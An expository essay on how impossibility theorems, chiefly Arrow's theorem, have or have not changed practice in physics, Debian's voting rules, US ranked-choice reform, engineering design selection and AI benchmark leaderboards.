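# What Impossibility Theorems Have Changed in Engineering Practice

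## What an impossibility theorem says, and how to tell whether it changed anything

An impossibility theorem proves that a stated set of conditions cannot all hold together, or that no procedure can meet a stated demand in every case. Economics has Arrow's theorem on combining rankings, computer science has Rice's theorem on checking programs, and physics has many, which physicists call no-go theorems. The proofs are rarely in doubt, but it is much harder to establish their effect on practice, meaning the work of people who design, build, buy, audit or regulate working systems. A proof can lead builders to choose a different design, or it can appear in textbooks without changing what anyone does. The theorem is famous in both cases, so its fame doesn't show whether it changed practice.

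A small example shows the form. Two engineers, Ana and Ben, must choose between designs X and Y, and they want a voting rule that meets three demands. It must always pick exactly one design. It must treat the engineers alike, so the result stays the same if they swap ballots. It must also treat the designs alike, so the result flips if every vote for X becomes a vote for Y and vice versa. Suppose Ana votes for X, Ben votes for Y, and the rule picks X. If they swap ballots, the rule must still pick X because it treats the engineers alike. But the swap also changes the vote for X to Y and the vote for Y to X, so the rule must now pick Y because it treats the designs alike. The same contradiction arises if the rule picks Y at the start, so no rule meets all three demands.

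Pairs of people choose between two things every day. They give one person a casting vote, keep the existing design unless both want a change, put the decision off, or bring in a third colleague to prevent ties. Each of these is a way out, meaning that people drop, weaken or restrict a condition so that the theorem no longer applies. They can also toss a coin. A fair coin meets all three demands as most people would read them, but it breaks a fourth, unstated demand that the ballots alone fix the result.

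### What clashes, and what has to go

In *No-Go Theorems*, the philosopher of science Dardashti (2021) identifies five ingredients of such results: a goal; assumptions about the world; mathematical structures that represent those assumptions; a framework for the argument, such as a particular physical theory; and background beliefs, usually well-confirmed facts that nobody wants to contradict. A no-go result exists when the assumptions, expressed mathematically within the framework, imply something that contradicts the goal or the background beliefs. For Ana and Ben, the unwritten demand that ballots determine the result belongs to the mathematics, because it comes in as soon as someone models a voting rule as a function from ballots to winners. The framework is the decision to vote at all, when they could have built both designs and tested them.

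An impossibility theorem proves only that at least one of its ingredients must be given up. Dardashti thinks it is usually a mistake to give up the goal, because concluding that the goal is impossible requires certainty about everything else, and the choice of mathematical structure in particular seldom has much independent support. People understandably tend to give up the goal because nobody has achieved it yet, while the other ingredients look like settled knowledge. Dardashti recommends instead treating no-go theorems, at least at first, as "go theorems", meaning lists of things to try changing.

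His two main illustrations come from physics. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof about hidden variables, extra facts about a particle that would fix the result of every measurement for which quantum mechanics gives only probabilities. One of the proof's four assumptions was that the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when no experiment can measure the quantities together. Quantum mechanics satisfies this assumption for averages, but the values in a single case cannot add up the same way. For example, an electron's spin can be measured along one axis, along a second axis at right angles, or along the diagonal between them, in units where each measurement yields +1 or −1. The diagonal quantity is the sum of the other two divided by √2. If hidden variables fixed all three values and those values had to obey the same relation, the diagonal value would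 be 0 or about ±1.41, which experiments never find.

Grete Hermann in 1935 and John Bell in 1966 objected that nothing requires the values to add up in single cases. The averages need to add up only when the hidden cases are mixed in the proportions that quantum mechanics describes. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, defend this reading and conclude that von Neumann overlooked the possibility of dropping the assumption that values add up in single cases. David Bohm had built a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, before Bell raised his objection. In *On the Impossible Pilot Wave* (1982), Bell recalled that he had seen "the impossible done" in Bohm's work.

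By the usual account, the proof closed the subject for thirty years. The physicists Jauch and Piron still called it a "rather decisive answer" in 1963, and Dardashti counts it among the theorems that stopped whole research programmes. Others doubt much of this. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argued that Bell had misread the argument. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, goes further, arguing that von Neumann claimed only that hidden variables would not fit the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics, which is true. Von Neumann's own words give some support to both sides. Early in the book he wrote that hidden variables would mean "changing the present theory in essential respects", and later that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false".

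Dieks's chronology shows that there was little serious work on hidden variables before 1952 for the proof to stop. Louis de Broglie, who had proposed a theory much like Bohm's, gave it up after criticism at a conference in 1927, five years before the proof appeared. Hermann rejected the proof and still concluded that looking for hidden variables was pointless. When Bohm's theory arrived, Einstein, Pauli and Heisenberg disliked it for other reasons. Einstein pointed out that, according to Bohm, a particle in a closed box can be at rest while a measurement of its momentum finds it moving. The one good piece of testimony on the other side is de Broglie's admission in 1953 that he had overrated the theorem's reach. So the proof did discourage someone who mattered, but it probably doesn't explain thirty years of silence on hidden variables.

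The Coleman–Mandula theorem is a cleaner case. In the 1960s, particle physicists wanted to merge two kinds of symmetry. Under the first, which concerns space and time, the laws of physics stay the same if an experiment moves, turns or travels at a steady speed. The second, called internal symmetry, exchanges types of particle, such as protons and neutrons, without changing the strong nuclear force between them. A merger might have explained why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass, and would have put particles with different spins into one family. After two narrower results by other physicists, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that, under five listed conditions, the two kinds of symmetry can be combined only without mixing. They called one of the conditions "both technical and ugly" and hoped that someone would weaken it.

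Most work on the merger stopped. Then, between 1971 and 1974, three groups mixed the symmetries anyway, in what became supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that a kind of algebra called a Lie algebra describes the symmetries, and nobody had listed this as an assumption. The three groups used a more general kind, the graded Lie algebra, which mathematicians had known since the mid-1950s.

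None of the founding papers cited the theorem. One group hoped to describe the neutrino, and another was extending a two-dimensional model from string theory. The physicists Wess and Zumino mentioned only in a footnote to a later paper that they had apparently got past the theorem. Dardashti uses the episode to argue that physicists should treat a no-go theorem as an invitation to look for a way around it. That seems like good advice, but the episode is a slightly awkward example, because the people who found the way around this theorem were working on something else.

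It is also still possible to change a theorem's framework. *Bell's go theorem*, a paper from October 2026, tries this with Bell's 1964 proof that no theory with purely local causes can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. The paper replaces the standard picture, in which reality is made of points, with one in which it is made of parts, and constructs locally causal models that exceed Bell's limit.

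An impossibility theorem can constrain physicists without constraining engineers, even when both accept the proof, because they are often asking different questions. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) considers what happens to results like Bell's when someone only wants a machine that produces the right statistics. Two ordinary devices that share random numbers in advance can imitate one standard entangled pair of particles if the first sends the second a single bit. Such secret signalling is too contrived to take seriously as an account of nature, but it is easy to build into a machine. Cuffaro imagines a man who insists that a sealed box in an airport hangar contains a quantum computer. To challenge him, a sceptic need only describe an ordinary machine that could give the same output with reasonable resources. The limit returns for harder tasks,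 where the ordinary machine would need resources that grow exponentially.

### Four kinds of result

How much room a theorem leaves depends a lot on the kind of impossibility it establishes. Ana and Ben faced a conflict between requirements, as do people who combine rankings or want a risk score to be fair in several senses at once. More data or a faster computer does not help with these conflicts, so somebody has to choose what to give up.

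Rice's theorem is a worst-case undecidability result. It shows that for certain questions about programs, every checking method fails on some input, but it doesn't show how common such inputs are. A method might still succeed on every program people actually write, or be allowed to answer "don't know".

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no method of searching or learning beats any other on average when every conceivable problem is given equal weight. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real problems resemble a uniform random sample of the conceivable ones.

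In the remaining kind, rival accounts fit all the evidence equally well, so the evidence cannot show which is right. Statisticians then call the quantity being estimated not identifiable. More evidence of the same sort does not help, but a different sort of evidence may, as may an extra assumption that someone is willing to defend.

### A test for influence

Three questions help to separate a theorem that changed practice from one that merely became well known.

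To tell whether a theorem changed anything, we can check whether practice differed before and after it. This is mostly a matter of comparing dates, which are enough to disprove some famous stories, as with de Broglie in 1927.

One sign that a theorem changed practice is that practitioners cite it in their own documents. Manuals, standards, design records and regulations are better evidence than academic papers, which cite theorems for many reasons. This evidence is still imperfect, because a document may cite a theorem that didn't influence it, and an engineer may rely on a result from a lecture twenty years ago without thinking to mention it.

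The most important question, and the hardest to answer, is whether people would have made the same choice without the theorem. The best evidence comes from people who made the choice before the proof existed or without knowing about it, or who had another reason that was sufficient by itself.

The answers sort the cases into four effects and a null result.

| Effect | What practitioners do | What would show it |
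|---|---|---|
| Redirected design | Choose a different system because of the theorem | Design records give the theorem as a reason, and earlier systems were different |
| Changed disclosure | Keep their system but begin to state which condition it gives up | New wording in manuals, reports or rules |
| Justification | Cite the theorem for something they were doing, or wanted to do, anyway | The practice is older than the theorem, or had a sufficient reason without it |
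| Discouragement | Stop attempting something that the theorem did not rule out | Abandoned work, and later success by people who ignored the theorem |
| Null result | Carry on as before | No change in practice, and no mention in practitioners' documents |

One theorem can have different effects on different groups. Cases where a theorem changed nothing are easy to undercount, because people who ignore a theorem seldom write about it.

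### The claim that every limit is a design rule

The most optimistic view of these theorems is in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis submitted at the University of Hong Kong in May 2026, where Guo (2026) claims that "every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule". Guo counts an impossibility result as a design specification only if it has a boundary that a designer can compute from known features of the system, a quantified loss for crossing it, and a constructive rule about what to do. Guo's leading example is a limit on how many steps of reasoning a language model can chain together before its accuracy collapses. Guo measured this limit at between 19 and 31 steps across twelve older models, and the rule is to hand longer problems to an external tool. Guo lists sixteen such specifications and says that Arrow's theorem, Rice's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems share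 the same three-part structure.

Guo writes that the idea of treating impossibility results as specifications would be weakened by results that offer no practical guidance except to avoid the problem entirely. Guo knows of no such results in the four areas of AI that the thesis covers, and makes no claim about other areas. The programme would also fail if its definition could not exclude trivial negative results. Guo acknowledges having the idea only while writing up the thesis, after years of regarding some of the same results as obstacles.

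That last admission matters because the view contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that somebody can write a design rule next to each theorem, and the second is that builders got their rule from the theorem. Guo's example is sorting. Any method that works only by comparing items needs on the order of n log n comparisons to sort n items, and a programmer can use this bound to decide when to switch to a method that does not compare, such as sorting by digits. The rule is good, but punched-card machines were sorting by digits decades before anyone proved the bound.

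Even the first claim only partly fits the example of Ana and Ben. Their theorem has a computable boundary of a sort, since the problem arises only when the number of voters is even, but it doesn't measure how much is lost by crossing that boundary. The proof also gives no reason to prefer a coin toss to a casting vote. If Dardashti is right that a no-go theorem never settles which ingredient to give up, then a design rule always needs something more than the theorem, usually a judgement about what the system's users can best do without.

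## Arrow's theorem and the choice of voting rules

Ana and Ben had trouble because two voters can tie. Adding a third colleague, Chloe, solves this when there are only two designs. But suppose someone then proposes a third design, Z, and the three engineers rank all three designs.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Chloe | Z | X | Y |

Suppose that, of three voters, Ana and Chloe prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Chloe prefer Z to X. Majority voting then puts X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, a cycle that cannot be turned into a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that every aggregation rule, meaning every method that turns several rankings into one, has this problem unless it gives up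 some other desirable property.

### The theorem and a short proof

Arrow's theorem applies when a finite number of voters rank three or more options. It lists five conditions:

- The rule gives a result for any combination of rankings that the voters might submit.
- The result is a complete and transitive ranking. It compares every pair of options, possibly as a tie, and if it puts X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it puts X at least as high as Z.
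- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group (unanimity).
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, and not on where anyone places Z (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No voter is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always become the group's whatever the others submit.

No rule meets all five. In *Impossible?*, the mathematician Malkevitch gives an older list with two conditions in place of unanimity: more votes should never harm a candidate, and the result should depend on the votes. He notes that Arrow's first version had a small technical error that later versions corrected.

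One standard proof, close to Arrow's own, is based on groups of voters who can force a result. A group is decisive for X over Y if the result ranks X above Y whenever all its members do, however everyone else votes.

The first step shows that a group with this power over one pair of options has it over every pair. Suppose a group gets X above Y on some set of ballots where all its members rank X above Y and everyone else ranks Y above X. By independence, it gets X above Y on every set of ballots with the same split. Now suppose the members rank X, then Y, then Z, while everyone else puts Y above both X and Z and orders those two however they like. The result has X above Y because of the split and Y above Z because everyone agrees, so it has X above Z. Everyone else's order of X and Z was arbitrary, and by independence nothing else on the ballots matters, so the group is decisive for X over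 Z. A similar argument, with members ranking Z, then X, then Y, and everyone else putting X below both Y and Z, shows that the group is decisive for Z over Y. Repeating these two arguments covers every pair.

The second step shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one. We can split the group in two and give one part Ana's ballot from the table, the other part Ben's, and everyone outside the group Chloe's. Both parts rank Y above Z, so the result does too. If the result also ranks X above Z, then Ana's part is decisive for every pair by the first step, because everyone else ranks Z above X. If not, Z is at least as high as X in the result, and since Y is above Z, Y is above X. Only Ben's part ranks Y above X, so Ben's part is decisive.

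Unanimity makes the whole electorate decisive. This decisive group can be shrunk repeatedly, and because the number of voters is finite, it eventually contains only one person, who is a dictator.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a companion result about strategic voting, which means misstating one's preferences on a ballot to get a better outcome. If a rule picks exactly one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, lets voters submit any ranking, and allows at least three options to win, then either it is a dictatorship or a voter can sometimes benefit from misreporting. Like Rice's theorem, this is a worst-case result, and it also leaves open whether voters know enough about each other's ballots to take advantage.

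### Ways out

By 1948, before Arrow's book appeared, the economist Duncan Black had found one way to avoid cycles. Preferences are single-peaked when all voters place the options along the same line, say from cheap to expensive, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from a favourite point in either direction. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting never cycles, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences aren't single-peaked. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last, but each of X, Y and Z comes last on somebody's ballot, so none of them can be the middle one. Black's condition probably holds for a committee that only has to set a budget, but probably not for one choosing among designs that differ in cost, weight and safety, and changing the voting rule won't make it hold.

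Voters can score candidates instead of ranking them. Ranking X above Y doesn't show whether the voter finds Y nearly as good as X or barely tolerable, and Arrow's theorem covers only rules that work from rankings. The physicist Sean Carroll points out on his blog Preposterous Universe that score voting can satisfy all of Arrow's criteria, although he doubts that anyone wants to score a hundred candidates from 0 to 100. Approval voting is the coarsest version, in which voters mark each candidate as acceptable or not.

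If voters score each option on its merits, taking Z off the ballot leaves the averages for X and Y unchanged, so independence holds. But a voter who always gives 100 to the best candidate and 0 to the worst will change the other scores when the worst one withdraws. Malkevitch adds that no fixed formula converts one voter's 84 into another's, as one does for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Voters can also still gain by voting strategically, because Gibbard proved a version of his result for ballots of any kind. For example, someone who honestly rates X at 100 and Y at 60 may do better by giving Y a 0.

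A city electing a mayor needs only a winner, so it could drop the demand for a full ranking. But the result can still depend on whether a losing option is on the ballot. Suppose a rule follows the majority whenever only two options remain, and picks X from the ballots in the table. If Y then withdraws, Z beats X by two votes to one. If the rule picks Y instead, X wins once Z withdraws, and if it picks Z, Y wins once X withdraws. Political scientists call a losing option whose presence changes the winner a spoiler, and no rule that follows the majority between two options can avoid spoilers altogether.

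That leaves independence, the condition that most public elections give up. Plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate, violates it badly. Ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the next name on each until someone has a majority, violates it less often. Condorcet methods elect any candidate who would beat every other in a two-way race, but they differ in how they handle cycles. Malkevitch gives an example in which 55 voters rank five candidates and five well-known methods choose five different winners, and the theorem offers no basis for choosing among the methods.

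Some critics conclude that independence was never a reasonable demand and that the theorem is overrated. James Broughel argued this on Econlib in 2023, using the example of a student who prefers a party to an evening of study until the student considers a third thing, getting into a good college. Readers replied that he had misunderstood the condition. David Henderson pointed out that college is a consequence of the student's choice, not another option. Pierre Lemieux explained that independence restricts the rule that combines preferences, not anybody's own preferences, so if voters would elect A over B, the death of candidate C a week before the election shouldn't change that. Jon Leonard cited the 1992 presidential election, in which Ross Perot arguably changed the outcome without any chance of winning.

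The replies are right about what independence means, but there is a better argument against it than Broughel's. If a voter places four other options between X and Y, this is some evidence of a strong preference, and independence forces the rule to ignore it. Eric Maskin, an economist and former student of Arrow's, has proposed a weaker condition that lets a rule use this evidence. His condition leads to the Borda count, which awards points by position. But in a public election, a party can create false evidence by nominating extra candidates. Independence is probably too strict as an absolute requirement, but it does guard against this kind of manipulation.

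### Debian's constitution

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, is a good place to look for the theorem's influence because its members wrote a voting rule into their constitution and argued about it on public mailing lists. The original rule came from the developer Ian Jackson, and another member recalled in *Re: Geez* (2002) that people accepted it without discussion because it looked sensible.

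In December 2000 Raul Miller proposed a replacement because ambiguities in the counting procedure had caused problems (*Re: Proposal*, 2000). Mike Ossipoff and Norman Petry, two members of a mailing list about election methods, had found more serious faults, and the project's secretary, Srivastava, collected their arguments in *RFD: Reviving Constitutional amendment* (2002). Read strictly, the constitution discarded every option that lost to any other, so in a cycle it discarded all of them. Its tie-breaker eliminated the option with the fewest first preferences, which encouraged manipulation.

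In Ossipoff's example, 40 of 100 voters favour A, 25 favour B, and 35 favour C with B second. If A's supporters honestly put B second, B wins, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. If they list only A, C beats B by 35 to 25. B still beats A, and A beats C by 40 to 35, which creates a cycle. The tie-breaker eliminates B, and A wins.

A committee recommended a Condorcet method called Cloneproof Schwartz Sequential Dropping, better known as the Schulze method. When the results contain a cycle, the method repeatedly drops the defeat with the fewest votes on the winning side until no cycle remains. In Ossipoff's example the weakest defeat is C's over B, with 35 votes. Once that defeat is dropped, nothing beats B, so B wins and the trick fails. Debian's *Constitutional Amendment* (2003) passed by 144 votes to 16, with Jackson among its seconders. Other software projects, including Gentoo and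 Kubernetes, use Condorcet methods to elect their governing bodies.

Neither the amendment nor Srivastava's summary mentions Arrow, although the members sometimes came close to his theorem on their own. Buck (2000) wrote in *Re: Condorcet Voting and Supermajorities* that "No voting system is going to be 100% 'fair' to all voters." In 2003, Jochen Voss objected to a proposed quorum rule that violated independence, since dropping an irrelevant option could change which of the others won. Miller answered, in an exchange quoted by Nerode (2003) in *Re: Constitutional amendment*, that the alternative Voss preferred had the same "problem". Voss wrote in *The Debian Voting System*, his guide to the finished rule, that its quorum and supermajority requirements sacrifice most of the good properties of Condorcet voting, and that most developers seemed to think this worthwhile.

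Debian's redesign can be explained without Arrow, because students of voting had known about cycles since the eighteenth century and a careful reader could see that the old rule broke down when preferences formed one. If Arrow influenced Debian, it was more likely through the habit of stating conditions and testing rules against them, which owes a lot to him. Voss defended the new method by listing the formal criteria it meets, which he had taken from a website on election methods. The American Mathematical Society's column *Voting and Elections* singles out Arrow's use of axioms in an applied subject as valuable apart from the theorem itself.

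The new method also didn't end the argument about strategy. In *Norman Petry and I (Ossipoff) recommended CSSD*, Ossipoff (2013) told the project that he and others had been "in denial" about the chicken dilemma, in which two allied camps are each tempted to withhold their second preferences from the other, and he recommended a different Condorcet method. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that any replacement would have some weakness of this kind, though perhaps a less troublesome one.

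### Reform campaigns in the United States

Campaigners for ranked-choice voting rarely argue from theorems. Hill (2026), in *9 Ways Ranked Choice Ballots Fix What's Broken in American Elections*, complains of spoilers, wasted votes and winners without a majority. A campaigner in Longmont, Colorado, quoted by Buskey (2026) in *Longmont, CO votes to adopt ranked choice voting*, said that the method lets people rank candidates honestly instead of strategically. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that no ranked method can guarantee this. Supporters can better defend the claim, reported by Mock (2026) in *Alaskans vote in support of ranked-choice voting for third time*, that the method reduces the chances of a spoiler.

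Sarah Palin was a spoiler in Alaska's first ranked-choice election, the special election for the US House in August 2022, because Nick Begich would have won if she had not run. Based on the ballots, he would have beaten either Palin or Mary Peltola in a two-way race. But he had the fewest first choices of the three, so the count eliminated him and Peltola won.

Academics and supporters of scoring methods cite Arrow more readily. In 2016 Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* reported that a panel of economists agreed unanimously that no voting system is perfect. Maskin credits Arrow for the same conclusion in an interview that score-voting advocates discussed under the title *Eric Maskin on Range Voting*. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, interviewed Arrow himself in 2012. In *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, he agreed that his theorem does not cover methods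 that measure how strongly people feel. He was inclined to think that scoring candidates in three or four classes was probably best, despite his worries about manipulation. This endorsement is useful to campaigners, but it was a tentative opinion and does not follow from the proof. For most of them, the theorem looks like a justification for their choice rather than the reason for it, since approval voting also appeals because it is very simple. The theorem may have influenced some who were choosing between ranks and scores.

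Ranked-choice voting has spread despite strong opposition. Ten cities used it in 2016. The total is now likely to exceed 50 cities, counties and states, with over 17 million residents, according to *A big night for ranked choice voting* (Sumpter, 2026). Sumpter runs FairVote, the main group promoting the method. In November 2026 Longmont, Colorado, adopted it with 56% of the vote, for use from 2029. Irvine, California, was on course to use it from 2028, according to *Irvine On Track To Get New Voting Method For City Council Elections* (Hicks, 2026). Honolulu voted it down, according to *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California* (Winger, 2026). Alaskans rejected repeal by about 53.5% to 46.5%, after an earlier repeal attempt failed narrowly in 2024. FairVote counts wins in 35 of the last 37 city ballot measures, but statewide campaigns have done much worse. In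 2024 voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon all turned the method down.

*Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting* (Skinner, 2026) lists 19 states that have banned ranked-choice voting and three that use it for at least some statewide elections: Alaska, Maine and Hawaii. *It's Official* (Griffiths, 2026), from an outlet that favours reform, says that all 19 are Republican-controlled and have no history of using the method. This is slightly overstated, because Cincinnati elected its council from ranked ballots for three decades and Memphis voters had approved the method before Tennessee banned it. Still, party control predicts the bans far better than experience with the method does. North Dakota's 2025 ban also covered approval voting, which Fargo was using, so being outside the scope of Arrow's theorem did not protect that method from a ban.

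Opponents of ranked-choice voting give practical or partisan reasons. Griffiths quotes Trent England, who runs a group opposed to the method, on longer instructions, slower voting and ballots that stop counting once every candidate ranked on them is eliminated. Skinner reports that Vice President Vance finds the system confusing and thinks whoever gets the most votes should win, while President Trump calls it a Democratic scam. Some Democrats also oppose it. In May 2026 a committee of the Democratic National Committee approved a ban on it for the party's 2028 presidential primaries. One member argued that ranked-choice voting suits elections with a single winner, whereas the party awards delegates to every candidate with more than 15% of the vote. *After pushback, DNC votes against changing rules around ranked-choice voting* (McCauley, 2026) reports that the full committee rejected the ban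 in August.

Ordinary politics explains this record better than Arrow's theorem does. Australia adopted ranked-choice voting for its parliament in 1918, and Cincinnati began using ranked ballots in the 1920s, decades before Arrow proved his theorem.

Arrow's theorem may also have a weaker effect, discouraging reform. Malkevitch suggests that because no system is perfect, reformers argue constantly about which one to adopt, and that an election result that seems unintuitive can then undo a reform. Burlington, Vermont, partly fits this description. In 2009 its ranked-choice count for mayor eliminated a candidate who would have beaten each of the others head to head, and voters repealed the system the next year. But the winner was also an unpopular mayor involved in a scandal over the city's telecom company, and in 2021 Burlington voted to bring ranked-choice voting back for its council elections.

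## Arrow's theorem in engineering design and in ranking AI models

Ana, Ben and Chloe disagreed because they wanted different things, and an engineer working alone can have the same problem because she wants several things at once. Suppose she ranks some designs by weight, by power-to-weight ratio and by cost, and then needs one overall ranking. This is like an election in which the designs are the candidates and the criteria are the voters. If she uses only the three rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to her aggregation rule.

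In *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, the economist Gaertner (2018) gives an example with four designs, labeled a to d in order of increasing power.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | a | b | c | d |
| Power-to-weight | c | b | d | a |
| Cost | d | a | b | c |

Design a ranks above b on two of the three criteria, b ranks above d on two, and d ranks above a on two, so majority voting produces a cycle. The Borda count avoids cycles by turning positions into points. With four designs, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. Designs a and b tie at 5 points, and c and d have 4 each.

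This scoring method violates independence. Suppose a supplier stops making d, and the engineer scores the remaining designs 2, 1 and 0. Design a now leads b by 4 to 3, although nothing about a or b has changed. Design d had ranked between b and a on power-to-weight, which made b's lead on that criterion two points instead of one.

### The dispute among engineers

In 1996 the engineer George Hazelrigg used the theorem to criticise methods that were popular in industry, such as quality function deployment, which converts customers' wishes into weighted technical targets. Customers as a group need not have consistent preferences, so there may be no group preference for a design team to satisfy. Hazelrigg wanted design teams to maximise the utility function of one decision-maker, who is a dictator in Arrow's terms. This function scores each design by how much that person values it.

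In *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999), Scott and Antonsson replied that the theorem has "only indirect application" to engineering. They argued that nearly every engineering requirement is for less of something, more of something, or a value close to a target. If so, preferences on each criterion should usually be single-peaked, and Black's exception to the theorem would apply. They added that before ranking designs, engineers can reject any that would break or be illegal to sell.

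Gaertner uses his example against this argument. On each of his criteria, either less or more of something is better, and the cycle still appears. Single-peakedness requires one ordering of the designs that works for all the criteria, so it isn't enough for each criterion to have a peak on its own scale. Among a, b and d, each design comes last on one criterion, which rules out any such ordering, as it did for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

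His example relies on unusual costs, though. If we order the designs by power, the rankings by weight and by power-to-weight are both single-peaked, but the cost ranking is not, because the most powerful design is the cheapest while the other three cost more as power rises. That could happen if d used a mass-produced engine, for instance. Scott and Antonsson's way around the theorem therefore works for only some projects, and an engineer can check whether hers is one of them before she picks a rule.

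Scott also co-wrote *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* (Dym, Wood and Scott, 2002), which defends the pairwise comparison chart, a grid with the same options along the rows and the columns. The engineer writes 1 where the row's option beats the column's option and 0 where it loses, then adds up each row. Dym and colleagues showed that this gives the same results as the Borda count, because an option's Borda points from one ranking equal the number of options below it, which is also the number of 1s in its row. They conceded that losing independence is devastating in theory, but doubted that it does comparable damage in practice.

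Maarten Franssen sided with Hazelrigg on the main question in 2005. According to Gaertner, Franssen held that the theorem applies both to a team that disagrees and to one engineer with several criteria, and he wanted engineers to study the rules that social choice theorists had already examined. One such rule, Kemeny's method, picks the overall ranking that disagrees with the individual rankings on the fewest pairs. In Gaertner's example, it gives the ranking a, b, c, d.

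Franssen also noted that design criteria, unlike votes in an election, are seldom equally important. Gaertner answers that an engineer can count an important criterion more than once. This is compatible with the theorem but doesn't remove the difficulty. If cost counts twice in his example, a and d tie at 7 Borda points, and removing c puts d ahead.

Much of the disagreement is about what the engineer knows. A voter's ballot may show only an order, but a design has a weight in kilograms and a cost in dollars, and Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use such measurements. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, asked both sides to distinguish between combining preferences and combining performances. An engineer who decides that saving a kilogram is worth $50 can add everything up in dollars, and dropping d will then never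 change the order of a and b. But no measurement of the designs supplies the $50, so she has to judge it herself. Franssen similarly objected that utility methods derive the weights from comparisons of whole designs, which they assume the engineer can already make. Both sides seem right, since the theorem allows a good weighted score but engineers can't get one from the criteria alone.

### What engineers did

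Carnegie Mellon University's *The Role of Social Choice Theory and Arrow's Theorem in Engineering Design* describes a project that examined how often the problem arises. Researchers collected people's real preferences among 3D-printed mugs, used these to simulate thousands of votes, and compared several voting rules. The Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, had the best chance of meeting all of Arrow's conditions and was the hardest to manipulate. It can still fail to meet the conditions, as in Gaertner's example, where a and b tie with two wins each, but a wins outright once d is removed.

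The dispute reached classrooms. Australian National University's *Pairwise Analysis*, a guide for engineering students, tells them to fill in their charts individually and combine them with the Borda count, citing the article by Dym and colleagues. Panchal's *Module 16 Group Decision Making*, taught at Purdue University, outlines Arrow's proof and covers its place in engineering design.

There is much less sign of the theorem's influence in industry. One widely used tool is Stuart Pugh's decision matrix, in which a team picks a reference design and marks every other design as better, worse or the same on each criterion. In 2019, 23 years after Hazelrigg's attack, *Pugh controlled convergence and social choice theory* described the matrix as "commonly used in systems design" and listed quality function deployment among other popular methods. Supporters of the matrix had meanwhile published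 simulations in which it led to better designs than a Borda count did, under a fairly wide range of assumptions.

Engineers who maximise a utility function can cite Arrow's theorem as a justification, but the standard textbook on such methods, by Keeney and Raiffa, dates from 1976. No major engineering standard or company manual seems to have changed because of the theorem, so it appears to have had no effect on engineering design outside universities.

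### Benchmarks as voters

People who rank AI models have the same problem as engineers, on a larger scale. They test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and combine the results into a single ranking called a leaderboard. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to leaderboards that average the scores, but it does apply to those that use only the order of the models on each task. HELM, a large set of evaluations from Stanford University, ranked models by mean win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons a model wins against all other models across all tasks. If no scores tie, this gives the same ranking as the Borda count.

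HELM's rule therefore gives up independence. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, two models tie with 10 wins each over nine tasks. A new model then joins, without changing the order of the existing models on any task, and one of the tied models moves ahead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17, a slip that doesn't affect the point.)

To find the worst case, the researchers took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven such leaderboards and searched the remaining models for the additions that would reshuffle the top group most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one model moved by half the length of the list or more. This worst-case result doesn't show how much an ordinary new entry would change the ranking.

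For seven leaderboards that average scores, they instead replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. The more the tasks disagreed about the models, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. This is to be expected, because if half of a task's answer key is random, every model's lead on that task shrinks by about half, which has the same effect as giving the task half the weight. Changing the weights affects the overall ranking a lot only when the tasks disagree. Zhang and Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems released its tools for measuring task disagreement and ranking changes as *BenchBench* (2024).

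In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in HELM's data on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. They treated measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Such cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks removes the cycles, but adding a model can then again change the order of the others. On world history, adding the less accurate Llama-2 to a list of 15 models pushed Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

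Those counts include any subject where a search found at least one bad case. The same researchers also tried 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The rate was high partly because four of their six measures were versions of accuracy and nearly always agreed. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it fell to 81%.

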